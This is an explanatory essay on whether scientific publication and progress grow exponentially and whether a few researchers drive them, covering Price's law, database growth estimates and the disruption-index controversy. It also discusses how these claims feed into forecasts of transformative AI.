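# Does science grow exponentially, and do a few researchers drive it? The evidence and its use in AI forecasting

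## What do the two claims say, and why do AI forecasters care?

Scientometrics is the quantitative study of science. It uses counts of papers, authors and citations to describe how research grows and who does it. Two claims rooted in this work come up regularly in arguments about the future of artificial intelligence (AI). The first is that scientific progress grows exponentially, and the second is that a small share of researchers makes most of the advances.

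Each claim has a weak form and a strong form. The weak growth claim is that output, meaning what researchers publish or patent, grows exponentially when measured by the number of papers. The strong growth claim is that progress, meaning how much knowledge or technology advances, also grows exponentially. The weak elite claim is that a few researchers write a large share of the papers. The strong elite claim is that a few researchers produce most of what matters, so science could do about as well without the rest. Anyone with a good index of the literature can check the weak forms. Checking the strong forms requires a way to measure advances, and the strong elite claim also requires a judgement about what would have happened without the other researchers.

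Both claims are older than the databases researchers now use to test them. In *The Frequency Distribution of Scientific Productivity*, Lotka (1926) wanted to determine "the part which men of different calibre contribute to the progress of science". He counted how often each name appeared in part of a ten-year index of chemistry papers, then did the same for a short historical table of physics that listed only outstanding contributions. In both sources, roughly 60 percent of the people appeared only once, and very few appeared often.

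Derek de Solla Price, a physicist who became a historian of science, made the growth claim and later combined it with the elite claim. Robert Merton and Eugene Garfield call him the father of scientometrics in their foreword to his *Little Science, Big Science ... and Beyond*. His early paper *Quantitative Measures of the Development of Science* (1951) measured output and found that, in normal times, the literature he counted doubled every ten or eleven years. Ten years later, in a passage of his book *Science Since Babylon* quoted in *The Birth and Growth of Scientific Journals* (2013), he proposed the strong form of the claim, a "law of exponential increase", which he explained by saying that each advance generates new advances at a fairly constant rate.

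Price (1965) makes both forms of the elite claim in one sentence of *Regular Patterns in the Organization of Science*. In a country with a million publishing scientists, he wrote, a thousand of them would account for half of the literature, "but probably for 70–80% of the important content". He got the half from a rule of thumb based on counts of papers. He estimated the 70–80% without such counts, reasoning that prolific authors tend to do more important work, though he admitted that the correlation was far from perfect.

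### Effort, output and progress

"Science" can mean research effort, output or progress, which makes it easy to move from a weak form of a claim to a strong one without noticing. Research effort is the people, money, computing power and, lately, AI labour that go into research. Output is what researchers publish. Progress is how far knowledge or technology advances. An invented example, battery chemistry in an imaginary country, shows how widely the three can diverge.

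| Year | Researchers | Papers per year | Discoveries per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 10 |
| 15 | 2,000 | 2,000 | 10 |
| 30 | 4,000 | 4,000 | 10 |
| 45 | 8,000 | 8,000 | 10 |

A historian who counts the papers in this field will correctly report exponential growth, even though the rate of discovery is constant. By year 45, each discovery takes eight times as many researchers as it did at the start, which can't be seen from the paper count.

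Whether progress is exponential also depends on how it is measured. Suppose each discovery raises the capacity of a battery by 1 percent. Ten discoveries a year then compound to about 10.5 percent a year, and capacity doubles roughly every seven years. Battery capacity grows exponentially even though the number of discoveries per year stays constant. So a statement that progress is exponential means little until its author says what is growing. In 1965, Price conjectured that the stature of a field might grow with the logarithm of its number of authors, because moving from 100 papers to 200 seemed to him about as hard for an author as moving from one to two. On that scale, exponential growth in the number of authors is only linear growth in stature.

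In 1951, Price warned that it is easier to measure something than to know what one has measured. He counted all papers equally, though some were obviously more important than others, and defended this by assuming that the mix of important and unimportant papers stayed the same over the period. He needed that assumption only to use papers as an index of activity. But if it held over the long run, important papers would multiply as fast as papers in general, and the weak growth claim would be substantial evidence for the strong one. Price also observed that sudden outstanding advances by individuals did not noticeably disturb his curves, which suggests that paper counts are a poor gauge of discovery. In *Could AI slow science?*, the computer scientists Kapoor and Narayanan (2025) call the suspected gap between rising output and lagging advances the "production-progress paradox".

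### Exponential, linear and S-shaped growth

A quantity grows exponentially when its increase in each period is proportional to its present size. If y₀ is the size at the start, the size after t years is

y(t) = y₀ · e^(bt),

where b is the growth constant. The annual growth rate is g = e^b − 1, and the doubling time, the number of years the quantity takes to double, is ln 2 / b, or about 0.693 / b. Bornmann, Haunschild and Mutz (2020), in *Growth rates of modern science*, give a simple case: at 10 percent a year, 100 publications become 110 after one year and 121 after two. The doubling time is then a little over seven years. With b = 0.05, g is 5.1 percent and the doubling time is just under fourteen years.

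Exponential growth is growth at a constant percentage rate, which can be low. Bornmann and colleagues estimate that the scientific literature overall grows by 4.1 percent a year, a rate a savings account can match, and so doubles every 17.3 years.

Exponential growth has some odd consequences, which are part of its appeal. Price noted that if the literature doubles every eleven years, researchers working at the current pace could reproduce all past work in about sixteen years (1/b, where b is the continuous growth rate). His best-known aphorism, that 80 to 90 percent of all the scientists who ever lived are alive now, follows from similar arithmetic. If the number of new scientists doubles every fifteen years and each lives for another forty-five, then seven-eighths of all scientists up to any given time are alive at that time. The aphorism would have been about as true in 1800 as in 1963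 if the growth rate was the same, so it is not evidence that the present is special.

Linear growth adds the same amount each year, however large the total already is. Price gave an example of a field that changed from exponential to linear growth. The mathematical literature on determinants and matrices doubled every 11.8 years from 1760 until about 1880, then grew by a roughly constant number of papers a year. He guessed that the research front had moved on and that the subject had stopped attracting new researchers.

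S-shaped or logistic growth starts out exponential and then levels off as it nears a ceiling C. At each moment the quantity grows at the rate

b · y · (1 − y/C).

While y is a tiny fraction of C, the term in brackets is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. When y reaches half of C, the proportional growth rate has halved. Extrapolation is risky because early data fit both curves about equally well and contain almost no information about where the ceiling is.

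Price, the man most responsible for the idea that science grows exponentially, thought its growth had to level off in an S-curve. He wrote in 1963 that if science grew another hundredfold, there would be "two scientists for every man, woman, child, and dog" (quoted in Today in Science History's *Science Quotes by Derek J. de Solla Price*). By 1965 he believed that growth had begun to slow around 1950 in the United States, the Soviet Union and several European countries, and he expected the transition to take thirty to forty-five years. In the meantime, he expected developing countries to keep the world total growing at its usual rate.

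### What the counts contain

A publication database lists papers with their authors, dates and, usually, references. Bornmann and colleagues used four large ones. Web of Science, which goes back to 1900, is the most selective about the journals it includes. Scopus, which the publisher Elsevier launched in 2004, is broader. Dimensions includes as many kinds of publication as it can, with records from 1665 onwards. Microsoft Academic collected its records by searching publishers' websites. These differences matter because a database can grow when science does not. Ioannidis, Boyack and Klavans (2014), in *Estimates of the Continuously Publishing Core in the Scientific Workforce*, caution that some apparent growth may come from databases adding journals that already existed.

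A citation is a reference in one paper to an earlier one. Researchers often use the number of citations a paper receives as a rough measure of its importance. *Top performers and top journals* (Kwiek and Roszka, 2026) reviews evidence that citations depend on the author's reputation and the journal's prestige as well as the quality of the work. Researchers who use citations to identify an elite are therefore selecting partly for visibility.

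Price used citations to explain why the literature should grow exponentially. He estimated that the average paper received one citation a year and that a new paper needed about twelve references. Each existing paper therefore gave rise to about a twelfth of a new one every year, which comes to annual growth of around 8 percent. This mechanism describes only the number of papers, which would grow just as fast if every paper were trivial.

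The distribution of papers per author is skewed, with most authors publishing few papers and a small number publishing far more, so the mean is a poor guide to the typical author. Ioannidis and colleagues studied some 15 million authors who published between 1996 and 2011. Among those who did not publish in every one of the sixteen years, the mean was 4.9 papers and the median was one.

The same study is a source for the often-repeated statistic that 1 percent of scientists write 40 percent of the papers. The 150,608 people who published every year made up about 1 percent of the authors, and their names were on 41.7 percent of all papers and 87.1 percent of those with more than a thousand citations. These figures do not show that progress needs only that 1 percent.

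One reason is that the study counts a paper as written by the core if at least one of its authors is a core member, so a paper by twenty people counts in full if one of them qualifies. Ioannidis suggested that many core members may be heads of laboratories who share credit for the several projects they manage, according to Physics Today's *Fewer than 1% of scientists publish yearly* (2014). In the invented battery field, ten of the original 1,000 researchers might each run a laboratory of forty people and sign all forty papers it publishes in a year. Their names would then be on 400 of the field's 1,000 papers. If everyone else left, most of those 400 papers would go unwritten too.

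A second reason is that a group's share of papers can overstate or understate its share of advances. The ten might sign 40 percent of the papers and make none of the discoveries, or sign 5 percent and make all of them. The figure for highly cited papers reduces this problem somewhat, if citations are a reliable guide to which papers contain advances. But it doesn't show whether somebody else would have made the same advances a little later, or whether the core could have made them without the measurements, methods and students that other scientists provided. These questions can't be settled from publication records alone, because they are about what would happen if some scientists were missing.

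The Spectator (1972) made that leap anyway, writing that the sociologists Jonathan and Stephen Cole had shown that "only a minority of scientists actually contribute to scientific progress at all".

### Where AI forecasts use the claims

The forecasts are mostly about transformative AI. Karnofsky (2016), in *Some Background on Our Views Regarding Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined the term for the grantmaker Open Philanthropy, now called Coefficient Giving, as roughly AI that brings about a transition comparable to, or more significant than, the agricultural or industrial revolution. *The Transformative Potential of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) points out that much of what people call transformative, such as AI reorganising how companies work, falls far short of this. Karnofsky's more detailed definition lists several ways to meet the standard. AI systems might be able to do the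 work behind most of the world's jobs or wages at about the cost of human labour, or an AI-centred technology such as autonomous weapons might drive the transition directly. The most relevant way here is AI that can do everything human scientists do in developing some other technology, which then brings about the transition. Forecasters who take this possibility seriously need a view of how science advances and who advances it.

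The crudest AI forecasts extrapolate exponential growth in science. Lagerkvist, in *Exponential Functions and Scientific Progress*, rejects the argument that general AI must be just around the corner because scientific progress is exponential and a chatbot is approaching human level on certain tasks. He objects that progress in surges is not the same as exponential progress, and that even a true law about science as a whole would not determine the pace of one technology. More careful forecasters model how progress depends on research effort, then estimate what happens when AI labour multiplies that effort. Their results depend heavily on the relation they assume. In the battery field, it took eight times the effort just to keep discoveries at ten a year; had discoveries risen in proportion to effort, there would have been eighty. Forecasters use the elite claim to guess how much AI would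 add by matching the best researchers. If ten people in a thousand account for nearly all of a field's progress, AI that equals the median researcher adds little, while AI that equals those ten, running in thousands of copies, could add an enormous amount. If progress instead depends on the many, large numbers of merely competent AI researchers would already speed it up.

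## Does the number of scientific papers grow exponentially?

The scientific literature has grown roughly exponentially, by a few percent a year for three and a half centuries, and has not levelled off. But no single rate fits the whole period, and estimates for recent decades range from about 3 to 9 percent a year, depending on what researchers count.

### Price's law and its expected end

Price held that the literature and workforce of science had been doubling every ten to fifteen years since Newton's time. In 1965 he put the total increase at a little under a millionfold in almost 300 years. A millionfold increase is about twenty doublings, or one every fifteen years.

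In 1963 he wrote that such growth, if it continued, would bring "scientific doomsday" in less than a century. His rule of thumb was that the change from free to saturated growth takes about three doubling times, however high the ceiling. This is consistent with the logistic formula. If b is the initial growth constant, the proportional growth rate falls from 90 percent of its initial value to 50 percent in ln 9 / b years, or 3.2 doubling times. He saw the first slowing in 1950, and three doubling times from then would place the breakdown in the leading countries between 1980 and 1995.

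The physicist David Goodstein (1994), in *The Big Crunch*, concluded that the exponential era had ended even sooner, around 1970. Price had drawn a curve of all the scientific journals ever founded, which rose tenfold every fifty years and would have reached a million by 2000. Goodstein put the actual number at about 40,000. American universities awarded about 10 physics doctorates a year in 1900 and about 1,000 in 1970, he wrote, and the number had stayed near 1,000 since.

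His comparison of journals is a little unfair, because Price's curve included dead journals and the 40,000 were all living. Price guessed that new journals add 17 percent a year and that 10 percent die, so there would be about 2.4 times as many journals ever founded as living ones. That gives about 100,000 journals ever founded, still only a tenth of what the curve predicted.

The bigger problem is that the number of journals is a poor measure of the number of papers, because a journal can publish more papers than it did the year before. *Please, no more scientific journals! The strategy of the scientific publication system* (2019) covers one decade of the Journal Citation Reports, a selective list of journals. The number of journals rose by 38 percent, from 6,443 to 8,860, while the number of papers per year rose by 54 percent, from about 905,000 to 1.4 million. In *The Price of Big Science*,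 Wagner and Kim counted publications and found that output was still growing exponentially, contrary to Price's prediction.

### Three and a half centuries in four databases

The most thorough estimate comes from Bornmann and colleagues, who used data from four databases: Dimensions (from 1670), Microsoft Academic (from 1805), Scopus (from 1866) and Web of Science (from 1905). All four series end in 2018. For each year, the researchers used the total number of papers published up to then. They imputed the missing early years by estimating five plausible values for each gap from the databases that covered that year. They then fitted their model to each of the five completed data sets and averaged the results. All the observed data from before 1805 come from Dimensions.

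Exponential growth is a straight line on a logarithmic scale. A single line fitted to the whole period gives an overall growth rate of 4.1 percent a year. The researchers then used segmented regression, which lets the line bend and estimates the years of the bends and the slope of each segment. Four segments fit the literature as a whole well, and a fifth barely improved the fit.

| Period | Growth per year | Doubling time | What was happening |
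|---|---|---|---|
| 1675–1809 | 2.87% | 24.5 years | Early modern physics, before large-scale industry |
| 1815–1881 | 5.62% | 12.6 years | Industrial Revolution |
| 1881–1952 | 3.78% | 18.7 years | Two economic depressions and two world wars |
| 1952–2018 | 5.08% | 14.0 years | Post-war expansion |

In the post-war period, the literature grew 5.08 percent a year, so the growth constant b is ln(1.0508), or 0.0496, and the doubling time is 0.693 / 0.0496, or 14.0 years. At that rate, the literature grew about 26-fold between 1952 and 2018, whereas it would have grown less than 12-fold at the previous period's 3.78 percent.

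Bornmann and colleagues also tested Price's S-curve. They compared models using a score that penalises poor fit and extra parameters, so lower is better. A single exponential scored 2,019 and a single logistic curve 2,206, so they rejected the logistic. This is limited evidence against saturation, because both single curves fit the data badly compared with the four-segment model, which scored −550. In the physical and technical sciences, the logistic curve did slightly better than the exponential (3,331 against 3,346). The researchers also fitted only one S-curve to the whole period since 1670, so they didn't test whether post-war growth is approaching its own ceiling. The post-war growth rate is better evidence against saturation, because world output grew faster after 1952, about when Price thought saturation was setting in.

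### Why counting references doubles the rate

In an earlier study, Bornmann and Mutz (2015) got two very different growth rates from the same database. They counted the 38.5 million papers in Web of Science from 1980 to 2012 and found that annual output grew by 2.96 percent a year, doubling in 23.7 years. Their records did not go back further, so they estimated earlier growth by sorting the 756 million references in those papers by the year of the cited work. By this measure, growth was below 1 percent a year until the mid-18th century, 2.35 percent until 1926, and 8.13 percent from then until about 2000. When they used only the references in papers from 2012, the rate for the most recent period was 9.2 percent.

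The number of references to papers from a given year depends on how much researchers published that year and how long ago it was. Authors mostly cite recent work, so the curve would slope upwards even if output had never grown. If output grows by 3 percent a year and papers receive 5 percent fewer citations with each further year of age, references rise by 8.4 percent from one cited year to the next (1.03 / 0.95 ≈ 1.084). The count also leaves out papers that nobody cites any more and includes famous ones many times.

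The problem is clearest after 2000, when the curve falls by almost 20 percent a year because the newest papers had not had time to collect citations. Bornmann and Mutz thought that ageing had inflated their estimate of 8 to 9 percent. They also suspected that Web of Science covered only a small part of the literature, so the 3 percent estimate may be too low. The later estimate of 5.08 percent falls between the two.

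### Smoothing and wider coverage

The later estimate also has weaknesses, and the first is its use of cumulative counts. Price chose cumulative totals in 1951 because they smooth the curve, but they also smooth out slowdowns. Suppose a field's yearly output has grown by 5 percent a year for a very long time. All its papers together then come to 21 times the latest year's output. If output stops growing, the total still rises by 4.8 percent the next year and by 3.3 percent in the tenth year, so a decade of stagnation looks like a mild slowdown. Price found that the years 1940 to 1945 set the literature on determinants and matrices back by about three years, yet when Bornmann and colleagues tried adding a segment for the Second World War, their fit for all publications barely improved.

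Their early figures need even more caution. For the physical and technical sciences, the model gives growth of 22.78 percent a year between 1793 and 1810, which the researchers do not explain. At that rate, the accumulated literature would have grown about 33-fold in seventeen years, during most of which Europe was at war. A change in what the databases contain seems more likely than real growth, especially as the Microsoft Academic series begins in 1805.

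Database coverage distorts recent figures as well. Bornmann and Mutz cite a study by Michels and Schmoch, who separated the growth of science from the effect of adding more journals to Web of Science. The number of articles in the database rose by 34 percent between 2000 and 2008, but the growth of science accounted for a rise of only 17 percent. Counting only that growth lowers the annual rate from 3.7 to 2.0 percent and lengthens the doubling time from 19 years to 35. Nobody has made the same correction for the whole period since 1670.

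Yearly counts avoid the smoothing. Daruka (2014), in *Confined to Grow?*, reports that the yearly number of items in two major databases had risen 300-fold since 1900. That is about 5.2 percent a year, close to the post-war estimate, though this figure would also be inflated if the databases had widened their coverage.

### More researchers, or more papers from each?

The number of researchers has also grown exponentially for long stretches. The world had about 50,000 at the end of the nineteenth century and more than a million in the 1960s, so the number doubled roughly every fifteen years, about as fast as the literature Price measured. According to *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* (2015), the scientific workforce in the United States, including graduate students and postdoctoral fellows, almost tripled in thirty years, growing a little under 4 percent a year.

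Co-authorship makes papers per researcher harder to measure. If two chemists who each write one paper a year alone start signing each other's papers, each now has two a year, but the field still has two in total. Longer author lists do not by themselves add papers to the literature, but they make every author look more productive. *Curbing the Ramifications of Authorship Abuse in Science* (2025) reports that the mean number of authors per paper rose from about four in 1991 to eight in 2024, and the median from three to five.

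Fanelli and Larivière, whose work Bornmann and colleagues summarise, followed more than 40,000 scientists who first published between 1900 and 1998 through the first fifteen years of their careers. Those who started later put their names on more papers but also had more co-authors. After adjusting for co-authorship, Fanelli and Larivière found no overall increase in papers per scientist, and in most cases a decline.

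Li, Niu and colleagues (2026), in *Behind the Paper Explosion*, found the same in computer science, one of the fastest-growing fields. They divided each paper equally among its authors, so a field's output equals its number of authors times the average share per author. That share is the average number of papers per author divided by the average number of authors per paper. On the preprint server arXiv, where researchers post papers before or alongside formal publication, these averages changed as follows:

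| Computer science on arXiv | 2010–2012 | 2023–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Papers signed per author per year | 1.54 | 2.36 |
| Authors per paper | 2.64 | 4.75 |
| Papers per author, credit divided | 0.58 | 0.50 |

Each author signed 53 percent more papers but contributed 15 percent fewer when credit was divided among coauthors, so growth in the number of authors accounted for more than all of the growth in papers. Even between 2022 and 2025, when AI writing tools spread quickly, it accounted for 98.9 percent of the growth.

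However, a new author is not always a new researcher. About three-quarters of those who first posted computer science papers on arXiv between 2010 and 2024 had already published elsewhere, so part of the growth came from existing researchers moving in. A laboratory can also add authors without hiring anyone, by starting to list its technicians on papers. This may help to explain why Hanson, Barreiro and colleagues (2024), in *The strain on scientific publishing*, reached a different conclusion for science as a whole. They counted about 47 percent more articles in Scopus and Web of Science in 2022 than in 2016, or 6.6 percent a year, and judged that the number of practising scientists had grown little, if at all. If they are right, scientists have recently been publishing more papers each, even after allowing for co-authors. The long-run evidence still suggests that the number of papers has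 grown mainly because more people do research.

Researchers may also split their work into smaller papers, a practice known as salami slicing, which would raise the count without any extra research. Bornmann and Mutz list it among the main weaknesses of paper counts but do not estimate its size. But *Accelerating Scientific Publication in Biology* reports that biology papers contain more data than they did a few decades ago, partly because more scientists compete for the same space in the top journals, which lets editors ask for more. So we can't assume that splitting explains much of the growth in every field.

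### The newest counts

The US National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics (NCSES) counts peer-reviewed articles and conference papers in science and engineering from a selection of Scopus. Its *Discovery* (2026) gives yearly totals up to 2024. *Safeguarding Scholarly Communication* (2026), from the STM Association, the publishers' trade body, gives a higher count of 6.3 million articles, reviews and conference papers for 2025. Saqr's *The State of Papers, Retractions, and Preprints* (2025) uses data from Crossref, where publishers register identifiers for their publications. Saqr did not filter the totals by type, so they include preprints.

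| Source | Period | Items per year, start to end | Average growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| NCSES | 2014–2024 | 2.19 to 3.53 million | 4.9% |
| STM Association | 2020–2025 | 4.4 to 6.3 million | 7.4% |
| Saqr | 2004–2024 | 2.28 to 10.12 million | 7.7% |

The paper counts in these sources differ by a factor of almost three. Even the STM Association, the publishers' body, gives inconsistent totals. Its *Gold OA continues to drive open access growth as the market matures* reports that nearly two million papers in 2025 were gold open access, meaning the publisher made them free to read at once, and that these were 44 percent of the total. That implies about 4.5 million papers, not the 6.3 million the association gives elsewhere. The NCSES series is the safest guide to the trend because it counts a narrower and more consistent set of publications, although NCSES's *Technical Appendix* notes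 that Scopus has kept expanding its coverage since 2016. All three series end before the surge in arXiv submissions in 2026.

Some of the newest papers are also fakes from paper mills, businesses that produce fraudulent articles and sell authorship of them. NCSES cites an estimate that paper mills' published output doubles every year and a half, about ten times as fast as the overall literature. At that pace, even a small share of fake papers would soon distort the total paper count.

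Twenty years of data also aren't enough to determine the shape of the curve. Saqr fitted an exponential, a quadratic and a logistic curve to his yearly totals. They explained 91.8, 91.9 and 92.0 percent of the variation, respectively, and diverged only in their forecasts.

China and India supplied about two-thirds of the world's increase in papers between 2014 and 2024. China's output nearly tripled, from 379,000 papers to 1.08 million, and so did India's, from 88,000 to 258,000. Without them, the world's output would have grown by 2.4 percent a year, a rate that doubles it in 29 years instead of under 15. The combined output of the United States, Germany, the United Kingdom and Japan rose by 1.6 percent in total over the decade, and Japan's fell. Price predicted that the world curve would flatten, which has not happened so far, but he also expected developing countries to keep the total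 growing while the leading countries levelled off, which describes this decade well.

### Wars, industry and money

The growth that remains after these tests is exponential within separate periods. The percentage growth rate is steady enough to be useful within each period, but it has changed by as much as a factor of two between periods. A forecaster who extends the latest period's growth assumes that whatever sustained it will continue.

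Bornmann and colleagues link the changes in growth rate to wars, depressions and industrialisation, but they matched the dates after finding the changes and did not test the causes. Their separate analysis of British data only partly supports the link. Growth in British publications fell to 2.62 percent a year between 1940 and 1948, then rose to 6.80 percent until 1959 and 8.65 percent until 1983, which fits a war followed by a recovery. The slowdown to 6.42 percent in 1983 fits less well, because it began four years before British economic growth slowed.

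Funding is a plausible driver of this growth, but it has limits. The United States spent about 0.2 percent of its national product on research and development in 1929, 2 to 3 percent by the early 1960s, and 3.4 percent in 2024, by NCSES's figures. A country can make an increase like the first only once, and American output has levelled off much as Price expected. China's increase came later. Its share of world research spending rose from 5 percent in 2000 to 30 percent in 2024, and it now spends 2.7 percent of its national product on research, compared with the European Union's 2.1 percent. For the literature to keep growing by 5 percent a year, other countries will probably have to expand as China did, or each researcher will have to publish more.

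## Has progress kept pace with the number of papers?

Progress has probably grown more slowly than the number of papers, but the best-known evidence for this is weaker than it seemed when it was published in 2023. Economists can study rates of technological improvement, and mathematicians can count solved problems, but neither method covers science as a whole. For a broader measure, researchers have asked scientists which discoveries mattered most, or looked for signs of important work in what later papers cite.

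### Comparing Nobel discoveries

In 2018 Patrick Collison, a co-founder of the payments company Stripe, and the physicist Michael Nielsen asked physicists, chemists and life scientists to compare pairs of Nobel-winning discoveries from their own field and choose the more important one. Clancy, in *Science is getting harder*, gives the example of a physicist choosing between the Compton effect (X-rays lose energy when they scatter off electrons), which won in 1927, and giant magnetoresistance (a magnetic field sharply changes the electrical resistance of some layered materials), which won in 2007. Collison and Nielsen grouped the discoveries by the decade in which the work was done and calculated how likely a discovery from one decade was to beat a discovery from another. If all decades were equally good, that probability would always be 50 percent.

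Physicists rated the 1910s to the 1930s highest, when quantum mechanics was developed, and their ratings generally declined for later decades. In chemistry and in physiology or medicine, the second half of the twentieth century was rated higher than the first, with no clear trend within that half.

Clancy thinks even the flat result suggests that science is getting harder. The number of scientists and papers rose greatly between 1950 and 1980, and the best discovery from a large pool should usually beat the best from a small one, just as the tallest of a thousand people is usually taller than the tallest of a hundred. This is a fair argument about discoveries per scientist, but it doesn't show that chemistry or medicine slowed down, since both could have kept advancing at the same rate with more people.

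The survey provides little evidence about recent decades. Its physics results stop at the end of the 1980s because only three discoveries made since 1990 had won prizes, as Collison and Nielsen explain in a passage quoted in Marginal Revolution's *Science is getting less bang for its buck* (2018). They found the shortage itself suggestive. Clancy reports a similar pattern across the science prizes. Before the 1970s, about 90 percent of the prizewinning papers had appeared within the twenty years before the award, but by 2015 the ten-year average was close to 50 percent.

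A surplus of good work would also make the wait for a prize longer. Suppose a committee awards one prize a year, always to the oldest discovery still waiting. If the field makes one prizeworthy discovery a year, there is no queue. If it makes two, the committee falls behind, and after forty years it is rewarding discoveries that are twenty years old. Anyone looking at the dates of the winning work would suspect a slowdown, even though the field is making discoveries twice as fast.

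Clancy doubts that the committees work this way, because they still honour recent work that they consider important enough. Emmanuelle Charpentier and Jennifer Doudna won in 2020 for CRISPR gene editing, less than a decade after their main discovery. A queue also can't explain why physicists preferred the 1920s to the 1960s. But the older discoveries have had longer to prove useful, and every physicist learned about them as a student, so familiarity may explain some of the preference.

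### Whole literatures

Prizes cover very few discoveries, so Clancy also reviews measures that cover many more papers. Chu and Evans found that as a field grows, a new paper becomes less likely to ever be among the 0.1 percent most cited. Milojević drew random samples of 10,000 topics from the titles of papers and counted how many were different. The number of different topics rose for most of the twentieth century, levelled off some time after 1970, and has recently fallen slightly. Because the sample size is fixed, the total number of topics could still have grown. An analysis of the keywords that authors give their papers suggests that it did, but more slowly than the number of papers.

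Academics also cite older work more than they used to. This could mean that the older discoveries were bigger, or that scientists are now older on average and cite the papers they grew up with. Patent citations are a useful check, because inventors have less reason to please senior academics. Among American patents that cite research, the average number of citations to papers from the previous five years fell from about 4 around 2000 to under 3.5 by 2015. This decline is modest and covers only the science that inventors find useful.

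### How the disruption index works

The most contested measure is the disruption index, also called the CD index (for consolidation and disruption). It is meant to show whether a paper displaced the work it built on. A paper counts as disruptive if later researchers cite it without citing its references, and as consolidating if they cite both.

To score a paper, researchers take the later papers, usually from the next five years, that cite it or any of its references. They sort these into three groups and count them:

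- F is the number that cite the paper but none of its references.
- B is the number that cite both the paper and at least one of its references.
- R is the number that cite at least one of the references but not the paper.

The score, as Holst, Algaba and colleagues (2024), in *Dataset Artefacts are the Hidden Drivers of the Declining Disruptiveness in Science*, define it, is

(F − B) / (F + B + R),

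which runs from −1, for fully consolidating, to +1, for fully disruptive.

In an example with six papers on batteries, paper A is an old study, and paper P, the one being scored, cites only A. Four later papers, W, X, Y and Z, each cite A, P or both.

| Later paper | Cites | Group, with complete records | Group, if the database has lost P's reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| W | P | F | F |
| X | P | F | F |
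| Y | P and A | B | F |
| Z | A | R | None |

With complete records, F is 2 and B and R are both 1, so P scores (2 − 1) / 4, or 0.25. Suppose the database has lost P's reference to A. No later paper then counts as citing one of P's references, so Y moves into the first group and Z drops out. F is now 3, B and R are zero, and P scores 3 / 3, or 1. Any paper recorded with no references also scores 1, as long as at least one later paper cites it. If all four later papers had cited both P and A, the lost reference would have changed P's score from −1 to +1.

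The index agrees with researchers in clear cases. In a check Hill describes, researchers named disruptive and developmental papers, and the scores matched their descriptions. But displacing earlier work is only one way to advance knowledge. An accurate measurement that confirms a theory and makes it usable may be very important, but later papers will probably cite it alongside the theory, which lowers its score. The index also handles simultaneous discoveries poorly, which is one reason for a new machine-learning measure described in Physics World's *Have you published a disruptive paper?* (2026).

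### The decline and the missing references

The best-known use of the index is a 2023 study in *Nature* by Michael Park, Erin Leahey and Russell Funk, which analysed 45 million papers and 3.9 million patents. *Disruption eruption* (Curry and Waltman, 2026) reports that the average score of papers in the study fell by around 90 percent between 1945 and 2010, to nearly zero, with declines across disciplines. Patents also became less disruptive. Park and his co-authors suggested that the decline might reflect "a fundamental shift in the nature of science and technology" (quoted in *The Illusive Slump of Disruptive Patents*, Macher, Rutzer and Weder, 2023).

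Holst and colleagues noticed that the histograms in the paper left out every work with a score of exactly 1. A bug in the plotting software had dropped 972,161 papers and 142,362 patents from the charts, but the calculations still included them. When Holst and colleagues removed these works from the analysis, the decline for papers almost disappeared and the decline for patents shrank substantially.

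They argued that most of these top scores were errors. In SciSciNet, an open database, 97 percent of the papers scoring 1 had no recorded references. The critics checked the original documents of 100 such papers and 100 such patents and found references in 93 of the papers and 98 of the patents. Incomplete records are common in other databases too. *Dimensions* (2023), which describes how to calculate the index in the database of that name, reports that 13 million publications there have no recorded references because the database never received the necessary information.

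Errors like these produce a decline in the average score if older records contain more of them. Suppose a tenth of the papers from 1950 are recorded without their references and score 1, while the rest average zero. The average for 1950 is then 0.1. If only one in a hundred papers from 2010 is recorded without its references, and the rest again average zero, the average for 2010 is 0.01, a drop of 90 percent with no change in the science.

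*Nature* published the critics' argument on 12 August 2026, three years after they submitted it, alongside a reply from Park, Leahey and Funk. The three had already set out much of their defence in a 2025 preprint, *Robust Evidence for Declining Disruptiveness*. In it, they reran the analysis with the critics' own statistical model, which has a separate term for works without references. The predicted score of papers still fell by 0.082 between 1945 and 2010, nearly as much as the gap between the average paper (0.040) and the average Nobel-winning paper (0.131). The predicted score of patents fell by 0.155 between 1980 and 2010.

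They also challenged the critics' data. Works scoring 1 made up 23.1 percent of the SciSciNet sample but only 4.3 percent of the papers from Web of Science, the database behind their main analysis. About one in five works in the critics' sample was not research, according to INSEAD, the business school where Park works. The sample included editorials, obituaries, book reviews and children's books. Such works often have no references for a database to omit. Of the 100 papers the critics checked by hand, 48 were also in Web of Science. It had the references of 45 of them, and the 2023 study had excluded the other three.

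This answers the evidence from SciSciNet well, but it doesn't fully answer the critics, who also found that the decline nearly vanished in the Web of Science data when they removed the top scores. The papers scoring 1 are only 4.3 percent of the total, but they can matter that much because ordinary scores are so low. They add about 0.043 to the overall average, which is only 0.040. If both figures describe the same data, the top scores account for practically the whole average. But removing every paper with a score of 1 also removes any whose score was correct.

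The two sides' results conflict less than their language suggests. The critics' nearly flat curve is a plain average that excludes the top scores. The fall of 0.082 that the authors report comes from a model that adjusts for changing citation practices and other factors, so its size depends on those adjustments. The authors also report that, after excluding papers without references, the average paper in SciSciNet fell by 15.5 percentile points. Because most scores are bunched closely together, a fall of that size in rank can be a small change in the score itself. Statistical significance doesn't help much in judging the size of the decline, because with millions of papers even tiny trends are significant.

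Excluding papers without references is already common practice. *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement* (2025), for example, counts only papers with at least one reference and one citation. But *Introducing multiverse analysis to bibliometrics* (2025) points out that papers with very few recorded references also tend to get inflated scores. A record that has lost nineteen of its twenty references therefore stays in the sample and probably scores too high. Missing references may thus also explain some of the decline that remains in the authors' re-analysis.

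### A test with shuffled citations

Another check for a spurious decline is to shuffle the citations at random while keeping the number of references each paper makes and the number of citations it receives. Shuffling destroys the information about which papers displaced which, so any decline that remains can't be a decline in disruption. Holst and colleagues found almost the same decline in the shuffled network as in the real one. Papers without references keep their score of 1 after shuffling.

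Park and colleagues objected that the shuffling also preserves most of R, the number of papers that cite a paper's references but not the paper itself, so the real and shuffled curves should look similar. They repeated the comparison with a version of the index that leaves R out. The index still declined for real papers but was flat for the shuffled network.

But that flat line is weak evidence. In a randomly shuffled network, hardly any later papers cite both a paper and one of its references, so B is close to zero and the score without R is close to 1 in every year, whether or not the decline in the real network is spurious.

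### What each side has conceded

Park and his co-authors accept that the plotting error affected two panels of a figure, but they say it changed none of their calculations. They defend including works without references, because several founding patents in biotechnology cite no earlier patents. In an interview quoted by Curry (2026) in *Meta Morsels 3*, Funk conceded more broadly that citations are "kind of far from the thing that we really want to measure".

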